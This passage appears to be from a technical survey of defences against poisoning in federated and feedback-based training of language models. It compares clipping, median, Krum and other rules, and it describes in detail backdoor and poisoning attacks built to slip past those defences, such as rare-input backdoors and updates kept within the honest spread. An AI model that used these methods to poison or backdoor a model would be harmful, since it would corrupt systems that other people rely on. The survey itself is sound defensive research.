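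The detailed results later in the paper do not match the table. There, model poisoning lowers accuracy on the handwriting task by about 2 points and data poisoning by about 5, so it is unclear which attack did more harm. Each run's score is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. This favours plain averaging, because a model that an attacker wrecks late in training keeps its earlier score.

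With norm clipping, losses at these shares were at most one point on all three tasks. Two more complex rules generally did no better. Multi-Krum averages the updates closest to one another, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter. In most settings, losses stayed below one point even with 1% of clients hostile. With 10% hostile on the handwriting task, the trimmed mean lost more than clipping did, although in theory it should withstand 25%. Clipping did worse than the other two rules only in a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile, where it lost just under five points and they lost nothing.

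Clipping takes about as much computation as averaging, since the server only computes the length of each update once. Multi-Krum computes the distance between every pair of updates. In a round with 5,000 clients, that is about 12.5 million distances, each between two vectors with as many entries as the model has parameters.

Much of this robustness comes from how rarely the server samples an attacker. On the handwriting task, 0.01% of the 34,000 clients is three or four. The server picks 50 clients per round, so it picks a hostile one about once every 200 rounds, or two or three times in the whole run. If the same share of a provider's accounts were hostile and it trained on 10,000 accounts at a time, each batch would include one on average. Each hostile account would count for less in the larger batch, but the long stretches without an attacker, in which the model recovers, would mostly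 disappear.

All of these attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite the best defences.

### The dispute over backdoors

Sun and colleagues tested clipping against backdoors on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker sent one hostile update in every round to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The attacker used the replacement attack, which multiplies the update by 30 when there are 30 equal clients. To stay under the clipping limit of 3 after multiplying, the attacker had to find a backdoored model within a distance of 0.1 of the current one.

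Limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected honest clients. A limit of 5 was not enough alone but worked better with a little added noise. The attack also weakened when fewer than 1% of clients were hostile, and when the attacker targeted more writers. Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker who planned over several rounds might do better.

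Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied with backdoors on rare inputs. In Sun and colleagues' tests, honest clients held correctly labelled 7s like those under attack, and their updates kept repairing the damage. Wang and colleagues chose inputs that honest clients almost never have:

- photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, labelled as trucks
- 7s from old Swedish church records, labelled as 1s
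- favourable tweets that mention the film director Yorgos Lanthimos, labelled as negative
- sentences about Athens, completed with a negative word

Few honest updates counteract such a backdoor, so it can grow through small steps. Wang and colleagues tested two attackers. One kept pulling its model back within the permitted distance during training, and the other changed only its own data and trained normally. Both got past clipping with one hostile client every ten rounds. The data-only attack needed the right mixture of rare and ordinary examples and often failed against Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The attack weakened when honest clients also held the rare inputs with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. Adding noise helped but reduced accuracy, more so on Southwest planes than on the rest.

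They also proved that, under mild conditions, a model that small changes to its inputs can fool also has a backdoor close by. The change to the parameters is at most

ε · √N / ρ

where ε is here the size of the input change that fools the model, N is the number of backdoored inputs and ρ measures how distinct the inputs look inside the network. Since most neural networks are easy to fool in this way, a limit that leaves room for honest learning may well leave room for a backdoor.

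The two studies are compatible. Clipping holds up when honest users' data covers the inputs under attack, and fails much more easily when it does not. Later work has mostly gone against clipping:

- *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) hid the backdoor in the parameters that represent rare words, which honest updates barely touch. Limits that kept the model's ordinary performance intact left the backdoor nearly as strong at the end of training. With enough noise to interfere noticeably with the main task, it still worked about 75% of the time.
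- Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, simulated the next few rounds of honest training and chose the update most likely to survive them. Under a tight limit, 100 hostile updates out of 20,000 left a backdoor that worked 60% of the time at the end of training, against 20% for the older attack. Krum and the median stopped it. Wen and colleagues regard clipping as necessary but not sufficient.

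In the benchmark of 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on handwritten digits. Norm clipping raised average accuracy under attacks on overall performance from 62.4% to 77.9%, but it barely reduced the success rate of backdoors, which was 75.6% with clipping and 76.7% with plain averaging. The share of hostile clients was far above realistic levels, which exaggerates the danger of both attacks, but the difference in how well clipping worked against them fits the other results.

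### Clipping in a provider's training run

A provider should probably clip every account's update at about the median length and cap the number of interactions per account. Both measures add little overhead once the provider computes updates by account, and together they stop one very active account from dominating a batch. They also make it easy to calculate how far hostile accounts could move the model. With η = 1 and 10,000 accounts in a batch, five hostile accounts can move it by at most τ/2,000 in one step.

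A user could not carry out some of the attacks that beat clipping. In Wen and colleagues' attack, for example, the attacker knows the model's parameters and writes its update directly. The attack on rare inputs, which works only through the training data, is closer to what a user could do, and clipping did not stop it. Those tests used small models and as few as ten clients per round, so they are weak evidence about a language model that learns from thousands of accounts at once.

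Clipping doesn't tell the provider whether an update moves the model in a good direction. If the five accounts try to make a coding assistant worse at Python in general, thousands of Python programmers push the other way, and their updates far outweigh the five accounts' τ/2,000. The same τ/2,000 has much more effect when the five reward a bad suggestion that appears only alongside one obscure library, because perhaps nobody else in the batch has used that library.

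## Replacing the average with a robust rule

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule under which values far from the rest have little or no effect, whereas clipping still averages the updates. The simplest rules handle one parameter at a time.

### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values that clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the point halfway between the middle two if n is even. It does this separately for every parameter. The trimmed mean also sorts the values, but discards the b largest and b smallest and averages the rest:

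(1/(n − 2b)) · Σ (remaining values)

In the earlier round of six clients, the honest ones sent 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the hostile one sent −20. The two middle values are 0.9 and 1.0, so the median is 0.95. With b = 1, the trimmed mean drops −20 and 1.2, and the other four values also average 0.95. Both results are within 0.05 of the honest average of 1.0, whereas the plain average was −2.5. Both would be the same if the hostile client had sent −20 million.

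If the hostile client sends 0.8 instead, both rules still give 0.95. The plain average would be 0.97, so the robust rules do slightly worse here than no defence. An honest client also sent 0.8, so nobody could tell the two apart from this round alone. A shift of 0.05 is small, but the attacker chooses its direction and can repeat it in later rounds.

### Geometric median, Krum and Bulyan

Other rules compare whole updates. The geometric median is the vector z that minimises the sum of its distances to all the updates:

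Σ ‖z − u_i‖

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates. Minimising the squared distances instead would give the ordinary average, as *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) points out. Without the squares, every update pulls on the result equally hard however far away it is, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a more distant one. The geometric median of a single parameter is the ordinary median, but there is no direct formula for many parameters. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) approximates it with the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm, which repeatedly takes a weighted average, each time giving less weight to updates far from the previous answer.

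Blanchard and colleagues introduced Krum, which uses only one client's update. The server first sets f, the number of hostile clients the method should withstand. Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, where n is the total number of clients.

1. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. It adds up the squared distances to those neighbours, which gives the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score.

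The score leaves out the most distant updates because two hostile clients could otherwise work together to get one of their updates chosen. One would send a vector so far away that the average of all the updates landed in an empty region, and the other would send exactly that average. The server would choose the second client's update, because no point has a smaller total squared distance to a set of points than their average.

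With six clients and f = 1, each score counts the three nearest neighbours. The value −20 scores about 1,310, while 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.06, and Krum breaks the tie by choosing the lowest client number. If the hostile client instead sends 0.8, the honest 0.9 gains a close neighbour and its score drops to 0.03. Krum then selects 0.9, so the attacker has moved the result even though Krum did not select the attacker's update.

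Multi-Krum uses more of the honest clients' updates, because it averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 5, it drops −20 and gives 1.0. But when the hostile client sends 0.8, the honest 1.2 has the highest score. Multi-Krum drops it and gives 0.92, so sending 0.8 does more harm than sending −20.

Both rules use only total distance, which can hide a large change to one parameter. Suppose the honest updates to a million-parameter model typically differ from their average by 0.1 in every parameter. Two honest updates are then about 141 apart. An update that matches the honest average everywhere except in one parameter, where it is off by 100, is also about 141 from each honest update. Krum would not treat it as an outlier, although that parameter is a thousand times further from the average than usual.

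Bulyan closes this gap by combining the two kinds of rule. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes how the server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time, until it has n − 2f updates. For each parameter, the server then takes the values from these updates and averages the n − 4f closest to their median. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 clients, so it can tolerate slightly less than a quarter of them being hostile, and six clients are too few even when f = 1.

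### What the guarantees promise

Theorists now usually measure these rules by a number κ. Suppose f of the n updates are hostile and the others have average ū. A rule has robustness κ if, whatever the hostile clients send,

‖result − ū‖² ≤ κ · (average squared distance of the honest updates from ū)

The result of a robust rule stays within a bounded distance of the average of the honest updates, and that distance grows with the spread of those updates. No rule can guarantee this once half the clients are hostile.

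*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) lists proven upper bounds on κ for most of the common rules. For Krum, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proved a bound of 6(n − f)/(n − 2f). *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) lowered the 6 to about 5.83 and gave the first proof that Multi-Krum, which engineers had long preferred to Krum, is robust.

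| Rule | Proven upper limit on κ | With 10 hostile clients of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.1 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 5.1 |
| Krum | 5.83(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 6.6 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 2.6 |
| Lowest κ possible for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 |

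The true values may be lower than these upper limits. Bareilles and colleagues also prove lower limits, which in the same case are 1.2 for Krum and 0.5 for Multi-Krum. The two ranges overlap, so the proofs don't show which rule has the better worst case. Multi-Krum did better in the experiments they cite, but its lower limit is four times the theoretical minimum.

The example behind that lower limit contains no outliers. Suppose ten honest clients send −1, eighty honest clients send 0 and ten hostile clients send 0.99. The honest average is −0.11. Multi-Krum drops the ten updates with the highest scores. These are the honest −1s, which lie slightly further from 0 than the hostile updates do, so the remaining updates average +0.11.

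The guarantees are weakest when the honest updates are mostly noise. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts that each sent a noisy update of length τ, the noise averaged out to about τ/100. If a tenth of the accounts were hostile, the trimmed mean's guarantee would allow an error of about 0.9τ, or 90 times that noise.

Krum's original guarantee requires much less noisy updates than that. With 100 clients, 10 of them hostile, Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires an honest update's typical error to be less than about a twentieth of the length of the true update. The error from an account that has left three ratings is far larger. A provider could average accounts in groups first, but if each account's error were ten times the length of the true update, it would need groups of about 43,000. With 100 such groups and Krum set to tolerate 10 hostile ones, an attacker would need only 11 accounts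 in different groups to break the guarantee.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, measure how far the trained model ends up from the ideal one. Suppose n clients hold k examples each and a share α of the clients is hostile. For a well-behaved class of problems, no method can have an error smaller than roughly

α/√k + 1/√(nk)

The trimmed mean achieves this, while the proven error for the median has an extra 1/k term. Adding more clients shrinks the second term but not the first, so it does not reduce the error from hostile clients if their share stays the same. With 10,000 accounts, 100 examples each and 1% hostile, the first two terms are each 0.001 and the median's extra term is 0.01. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constants, but they suggest that the median suits clients with plenty of data better than users who each leave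 a little feedback.

All of these statistical results assume that honest clients draw their examples from the same source, which users of a chatbot do not.

### Guessing the number of hostile clients

The trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all need the server to choose f in advance. Chen, Su and Xu assume that the server can estimate f from past failures. This assumption is reasonable for machines that crash, but less so for an attacker who can open more accounts.

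Chen, Zhang and Huang prove that underestimating f can make the error arbitrarily large. Suppose two of the six clients send −20 and the others send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A trimmed mean with b = 1 removes only one of the −20s and gives −4.25, which is worse than the plain average's result against one attacker.

Overestimating the number of hostile clients reduces accuracy even if nobody attacks. If the server prepares for f̂ hostile clients and there are really f, κ is at least f̂/(n − f − f̂). With 100 honest clients, the minimum κ is 0.11 if the server prepares for 10 hostile clients and 0.67 if it prepares for 40. The median has no such setting and always guards against nearly half the clients, so its κ with 100 honest clients is 0.96.

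### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Robust rules make an attacker send plausible updates, and several attacks work out how much damage a plausible update can do.

In *A Little Is Enough*, the attacker estimates the average μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values for each parameter, and all its clients send the same value, z standard deviations away from μ. The attacker picks z so that a few honest clients are likely to lie further out, which makes the hostile value the median. Baruch and colleagues give the example of 24 hostile clients out of 50, where the attacker needs two honest clients beyond its value to reach a majority of 26. Two out of 50 is 4%, and 4% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average, so z = 1.75.

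The same attack works on Krum when z is small. Two honest updates differ by random noise in each of the d parameters, so the squared distance between them is about 2dσ². The hostile update has a fixed offset and no noise, so its squared distance from each honest update is about (1 + z²)dσ². When z is below 1, the hostile update is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, and Krum selects it even if only one client sends it.

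With 20% of clients hostile, the attack lowered a CIFAR10 model's accuracy by 50%, and a variant planted backdoors without hurting accuracy. The attacker must know roughly what honest updates look like. If its own clients hold data from the same source, it can use them to estimate μ and σ without seeing the honest updates.

A realistic number of hostile clients can do much less to the median. If 1% of clients are hostile, the median can move no further than the honest clients' 50.5th percentile, which is about 0.013σ from the middle. That is similar to the 0.01σ of ordinary noise in an average of 10,000 accounts. But the noise changes direction from round to round, while the attacker can keep pushing in the same direction. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises the earlier attacks for coordinating hostile clients within each round but not across rounds.

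Inner-product manipulation works because the guarantees limit the result's distance from the honest average but not its direction. Training makes progress only if the result points broadly the same way as the true gradient, so that their inner product is positive. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) gives a small example. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two hostile clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. The attack becomes easier late in training, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the honest clients' noise remains.

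To attack Krum, the hostile clients all send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number. Because their updates are identical, each has close neighbours and gets a low score. Xie and colleagues tested the attacks with 25 clients, of which 12 were hostile against the median and 11 against Krum. Their proofs also cover only cases where almost half the clients are hostile, and assume an attacker who can see every honest update.

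*Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduces the min-max attack. The attacker starts from the average of the honest updates and moves as far as possible in a harmful direction, such as directly backwards, while keeping its greatest distance from any honest update no larger than the greatest distance between two honest updates. In the round of six clients, the honest updates are at most 0.4 apart and the highest is 1.2, so the attack would send 0.8, the hostile value used in the earlier examples.

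The attacker doesn't need to know which rule the server uses. If it can't see the honest updates, it can instead use updates that its own clients compute from clean data. With 20% of clients hostile and no access to the others' updates, the attacks that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed for an unknown rule lowered accuracy on CIFAR10 by 44.5 points in one test, compared with 30 for the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. Versions tailored to the server's rule lowered it by 45.6 points, so keeping the rule secret would have helped very little.

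A user of a deployed model cannot see other users' updates, and normally cannot compute their own because the provider keeps the parameters private. Even the weakest attacker that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider receives the current model every round and can send any vector. An ordinary user has neither advantage, and can only guess what other people ask and how they rate the answers. These attacks therefore overstate what users can do to a closed model. If the provider published the parameters, an attacker could at least compute updates at home and adjust its prompts until those updates looked ordinary.

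### How the rules did in a common benchmark

Most papers on defences test them against a few attacks chosen by the researchers. The FLPoison benchmark, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10. With two training algorithms and two levels of heterogeneity, that made 2,040 combinations.

The table gives the average accuracy under the eight attacks on overall accuracy and the average success rate of the seven targeted attacks, most of which plant backdoors. A good defence has high accuracy and a low success rate.

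| Rule | Accuracy, MNIST | Accuracy, CIFAR10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% | 69.2% | 62.2% |
| Geometric median | 59.5% | 66.8% | 62.5% | 51.7% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
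| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% | 27.8% | 11.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

None of the classic rules did well at both tasks. On MNIST, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all lost more accuracy than plain averaging. But Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan blocked targeted attacks far better than the median and the trimmed mean, especially on CIFAR10.

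The more successful defences at the bottom of the table do more than compute a robust statistic. DnC finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates furthest out along it. FLTrust needs a small clean dataset on the server, and gives weight only to updates that point in a similar direction to the server's own update. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. The worst defence was bucketing, which averages random groups of updates before applying Krum and reached only 38.5% accuracy on MNIST under attacks on overall accuracy.

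Simple attacks sometimes did more damage than subtle ones. *A Little Is Enough* lowered average accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.6%, but on CIFAR10 only from 71.2% to 70.1%, because the recommended z was too small for CIFAR10. Sending random noise lowered CIFAR10 accuracy to 50.3%. BadNets, which only adds a trigger to some of the training images and changes their labels, was the most successful targeted attack. Averaged over all the defences, it succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR10. It requires no knowledge of other clients' updates, so it is the closest to what a user could do with prompts and ratings. In these tests, 20 of every 64 images in the hostile clients' batches carried the trigger. A user who planted fewer would presumably be harder for Krum to spot, but also less influential.

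Nearly every defence did worse when data was spread unevenly across clients. When clients took a single training step per round on MNIST, uneven data lowered average accuracy under attack from 91.9% to 52.3% for the median, from 94.4% to 55.0% for FLAME and from 95.1% to 66.1% for DnC, but only from 95.4% to 88.3% for FLTrust. In the same setting, targeted attacks on Multi-Krum succeeded 44.4% of the time with uneven data and 11.8% with even data. On CIFAR10 their success rate stayed at about 9%, but Multi-Krum's accuracy dropped from 73.7% to 52.0%. Some of that loss comes from the uneven data itself, which lowers accuracy even without an attack.

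The benchmark also varied how many of its 50 clients were hostile. As the hostile share rose from 10% to 48%, Krum lost about 35 points of accuracy and FLAME about 20, while DnC and FLTrust lost about one. Even 10% is far above a realistic share of hostile clients.

### Which rules a provider could afford

For n updates with d parameters each, computing the median takes time proportional to dn, as averaging does. The trimmed mean takes time proportional to dn · log n, and the geometric median needs a pass through all the updates for each iteration. Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan compare every pair of updates, so they take time proportional to dn². On FLPoison's small digit model, most of the robust statistics took 15 to 53 times as long as averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which inspects each client's network in detail, took 1.7 million times as long.

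A provider with millions of users can sample 10,000 accounts for each step, but Krum would still have to compare about 50 million pairs of updates. For a model the size of Composer 2, each update would have a trillion parameters.

Shrinking the updates with a random projection solves most of this problem. Comparing 50 million pairs of updates, each shrunk to 4,000 numbers, takes about 200 billion multiplications, which one modern AI processor can do in less than a second. A million accounts would take a few minutes. The provider would compute each account's update once to shrink it, run Multi-Krum on the shrunken versions, and then compute the selected updates again to average them. This nearly doubles the gradient computation, but it avoids storing 21 petabytes of updates. The same method works for the geometric median, because its weights depend only on distances.

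The median, the trimmed mean and the second stage of Bulyan need every account's value for each parameter, which a random projection does not keep. They are practical if training changes only a small adapter. At two bytes per parameter, an adapter of 10 million parameters takes 20 megabytes per account, or 200 gigabytes for 10,000 accounts. For the full model, the provider could divide the accounts into 100 groups, average within each group and take the median of the averages, which would need about 208 terabytes. But an attacker with one account in each of 50 groups, or 0.5% of all the accounts, could set the result.

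Learned weights have the same storage problem. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, train a weight for each client along with the model and set some weights to zero to exclude suspicious clients. The server holds all n updates in memory and contacts every client twice per round. They designed the method for federations of hospitals or banks, where n is small.

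Multi-Krum and the geometric median are therefore the most practical choices for the full parameters of a very large model. Multi-Krum has done better against targeted attacks, but the provider has to guess f, the number of malicious updates, and the method may discard updates from honest users with unusual needs.

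## When honest users disagree

Robust rules can override honest users even when nobody attacks. They return something close to a typical update, and there may not be one when users want different things. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) gives three examples.

Suppose an odd number of clients each send +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average is close to 0, but the median, Krum and Bulyan all return either +1 or −1, however many clients there are. If 51 clients send +1 and 50 send −1, the median is +1, and it becomes −1 if a single client switches from +1 to −1.

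A skewed distribution causes a smaller but steadier error. Suppose the clients' values have density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, so most are close to 1 and a few are much larger. Their average is 1.5 and their median is about 1.26, so a server that used the median would underestimate the average by 16% in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues expect data like this in language tasks.

They also ran a test on handwritten digits in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed another, an eighth a third, and so on. Each of 16 clients computed its update from one image at a time, so most updates in a round came from the two most common digits. The median, the geometric median and Krum learned only those two, which capped their accuracy at 75%. The trimmed mean and centered clipping were not limited in this way, because they still use some of the unusual updates. All the clients drew from the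 same pool of images, so larger batches would have solved the problem by making each update cover more digits.

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) found that larger batches don't help when the clients hold different data. When they sorted the digits among 20 honest clients, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the median 80.4%. They also designed an attack for this situation, in which the hostile clients copy one honest client's update, so that no filter can remove the copies without removing the original. With 5 hostile clients out of 25, Krum reached 37.3% accuracy, while plain averaging still reached 92.7%.

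### Why a rule cannot tell a minority from an attack

The usual measure of honest disagreement, or heterogeneity, is ζ², the average squared distance between each honest client's true gradient and the mean of those gradients. A true gradient is one computed from unlimited data, so ζ² leaves out the noise from having only a few ratings per user. It is zero if all honest users want the same thing, and it does not shrink as users supply more data.

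Suppose 90 of 100 accounts want a parameter to be 0 and ten want it to be 1. If all 100 are honest, the best compromise is 0.1. If the ten are hostile and are imitating people who want 1, the right answer is 0. The server receives identical updates in both cases, so any rule gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong by at least 0.05 in at least one case.

Karimireddy and colleagues turn this into a general lower bound. With f hostile clients out of n, an attacker can always find a case in which the squared gradient left over after training is at least

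(f/n) · ζ²/4

In the example, ζ² is about 0.1, which gives a floor of 0.0025, or 0.05 squared. Longer training does not lower this floor, because the updates do not contain the missing information.

When only 0.1% of accounts are hostile, the floor is low, corresponding to a gradient of about 1.6% of ζ. But the guarantees for actual rules are far looser. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that long training with a rule of robustness κ leaves a squared gradient of at most 4κζ². With 10 hostile clients out of 100, that bound is about 20ζ² for the median, while the floor is 0.025ζ². The squared gradient reached in practice lies somewhere in between, and only experiments can narrow the range.

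The guarantees also have a drawback even when there is no attack. In their work on misjudging the number of hostile clients, Chen and colleagues consider 90 clients who send 0 and ten who send 1. A rule with a κ guarantee against ten hostile clients must meet it even if these ten are the hostile ones. In that case the other 90 agree perfectly, so the guarantee allows no error and the rule must return exactly 0. If the ten are in fact honest, they have no influence on the result. A provider that decides how many hostile accounts to prepare for is therefore also deciding how large a minority the model may ignore.

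Norm clipping offers no such guarantee and so avoids this drawback. With a clipping limit of 1 or more, the result is 0.1, and the ten accounts keep their tenth of the influence whether they are honest or not.

### Bucketing and mixing

Bucketing shuffles the updates at random, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example of clients who send +1 or −1, about half of all pairs average 0, a quarter average +1 and a quarter average −1, so the median of these averages is 0, the correct value.

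Karimireddy and colleagues tested buckets of two on clients with different data:

| Rule | No attacker | No attacker, bucketing | Copying attack | Copying attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |

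Bucketing helped every rule that had failed, and centered clipping hardly needed it. But one hostile update corrupts its whole bucket, so the hostile share can grow by up to a factor of s, the bucket size. With buckets of two, the median also stays at 0 for the minority of ten in a hundred, because most buckets contain none of them. In a large batch with buckets of ten, about 35% of buckets would contain no member of the minority and 39% would contain exactly one, so the median would be 0.1. But an attacker with 5% of the accounts would then corrupt about 40% of the buckets, and one with 7% would corrupt more than half.

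Nearest-neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. This draws the honest updates together without random grouping. The test used 17 clients, 4 of them hostile, and the digit data differed extremely from client to client. The table gives each rule's accuracy under the attack, out of five, that lowered it most. Plain averaging reached 98.0% without an attack.

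| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

Each score is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so the final models may have been less accurate. Still, mixing greatly improved every rule's worst case, and bucketing made the geometric median worse.

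The theory is less encouraging at that hostile share. Mixing changes a rule's κ to at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). With one hostile client in 100, the median's limit falls from about 4.1 to 0.41. With ten, it rises from 5.1 to 5.4, so the proof does not guarantee any gain.

Mixing also fails to preserve the influence of a minority of f or fewer clients. If 90 clients send 0, ten send 1 and f is 10, mixing replaces each 0 with an average of 90 updates that are all 0, so the median of the mixed updates is 0. If the server sets f to 5 instead, each of those averages includes five of the minority's updates, and the median is about 0.053, roughly half the 0.1 that plain averaging would give. Like Krum, mixing has to compare every pair of updates.

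### Clusters and personal models

A provider could instead sort accounts into clusters whose updates point in similar directions, and then apply a robust rule or train a separate model within each cluster. This would compare Danish speakers with other Danish speakers. But an attacker needs only 100 accounts to make up half of a cluster of 200, and can choose which cluster to join by imitating its members. A small cluster also averages out less noise.

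Personalisation gives each user a partly separate model. In *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024) study models partway between one trained on a client's own data and one trained with everybody. They derive when full collaboration does strictly worse than a tuned level of partial collaboration, and how far to reduce collaboration as clients' data differ more and the tolerated share of hostile clients grows.

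In a simple case, let a be the squared error of a model trained on one user's data alone, which is all noise, and let b be the squared error of the shared model for that user, caused by other people's different wishes and by attackers. The best weight on the shared model is a/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, that is 80%. If attackers raise b to 1, it falls to 50%. Most chatbot users leave so little feedback that a would be very large and the best weight close to 100%, so personalisation protects heavy users much better than occasional ones.

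Averaging can fail even without an attacker when participants train for many steps on different data. *LEAN* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented archipelago in which each type of island has mostly one of three species of bird. Each island trained a small adapter to tell the species apart, and the server averaged the results. Accuracy sometimes passed 80% and at one point fell below 60%, although the birds were easy to distinguish. Hu and colleagues avoid averaging by passing pieces of an adapter from one participant to the next. That leaves no step at which to apply a median, so a hostile participant's changes would go straight into the shared pieces unless the server checked them.

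A provider that trains separate copies of a model on groups of accounts could recreate the archipelago's problem. Grouping accounts by country or profession would produce the same kind of islands, while random groups would each contain a similar mix of users.

### Whose feedback gets lost

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 accounts in a batch write in Icelandic. For a parameter that matters mainly for Icelandic, the other 9,900 accounts send values near zero, so the median is near zero. A trimmed mean that discards the top and bottom 1% could remove every Icelandic value. The loss would be less complete in a large model, because its languages share most of its parameters, but it would resemble the median's failure to learn the eight digits. Clipping would leave Icelandic speakers with their 1% of the influence.

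Experts who correct a popular error face a different problem, because they rate the same answers as everyone else. Suppose 95 of 100 people approve of an answer with an outdated drug dose, and the other five, all pharmacists, reject it. A correct answer gets 97 approvals. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the averages are 0.95 and 0.97, so training on the average slightly favours the correct answer. The median is 1 for both, so the pharmacists' ratings make no difference if training uses the median.

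Some users have needs that the conversation does not reveal. A blind programmer may reject every reply that contains a diagram, though most users like diagrams. If the programmer mentions using a screen reader, a model can learn to leave diagrams out in such conversations. Otherwise the ratings look odd, and a rule that drops outliers may discard them.

Accuracy averaged over all users hides losses like these. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) criticises standard tests for using 20 to 100 artificial clients, and instead uses real divisions between hospitals to examine which hospitals are worse off under a robust rule. It also points out that when clients are weighted by how much data they hold, an attacker needs a large share of the data rather than a large share of the clients. If Cursor weighted accounts by usage and took a weighted median, the most active tenth of its users,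 who consume nearly two-thirds of the tokens, could determine the result on their own.

Adding privacy noise may make matters worse. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that fairness collapsed for the rarer classes of network traffic when a server combined the median with such noise. The clients all had similar data, and the loss would probably be larger if their data differed. However, this result comes from one dataset and one aggregation rule, and badly matched noise and learning-rate settings caused some of the collapse.

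A provider can give extra weight to people whom the model serves badly, but attackers can exploit this. *FUSE* (2026) gives clients more influence the worse the shared model does on their data, and screens clients to remove fakes. Its tests add four fake clients to ten honest ones in each attacked round, and check whether the badly served honest clients survive the screening. The server needs 20 trusted examples of each class, which are easy to get for labelled images and much harder for opinions about chatbot replies.

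Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, come closest to the case of a deployed chatbot. They trained a two-billion-parameter Google model to predict answers to 2,554 survey questions, and treated each country as one client with its own reward model. They compared four ways of combining the countries' rewards:

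- the average
- the lowest reward, so that no country is left behind
- the highest reward
- an adaptive scheme that gives more weight to countries the model has served badly so far

They recommend the adaptive scheme, but their results support it only weakly. When the model had to rank answers and was trained on a score for placing them in the right positions, the adaptive scheme raised the average score across countries from 0.58 to 0.61. The worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive scheme, 0.47 under plain averaging and 0.44 under the lowest-reward rule. The adaptive scheme switches to plain averaging whenever the countries' rewards are similar, so in some tests the two gave identical results.

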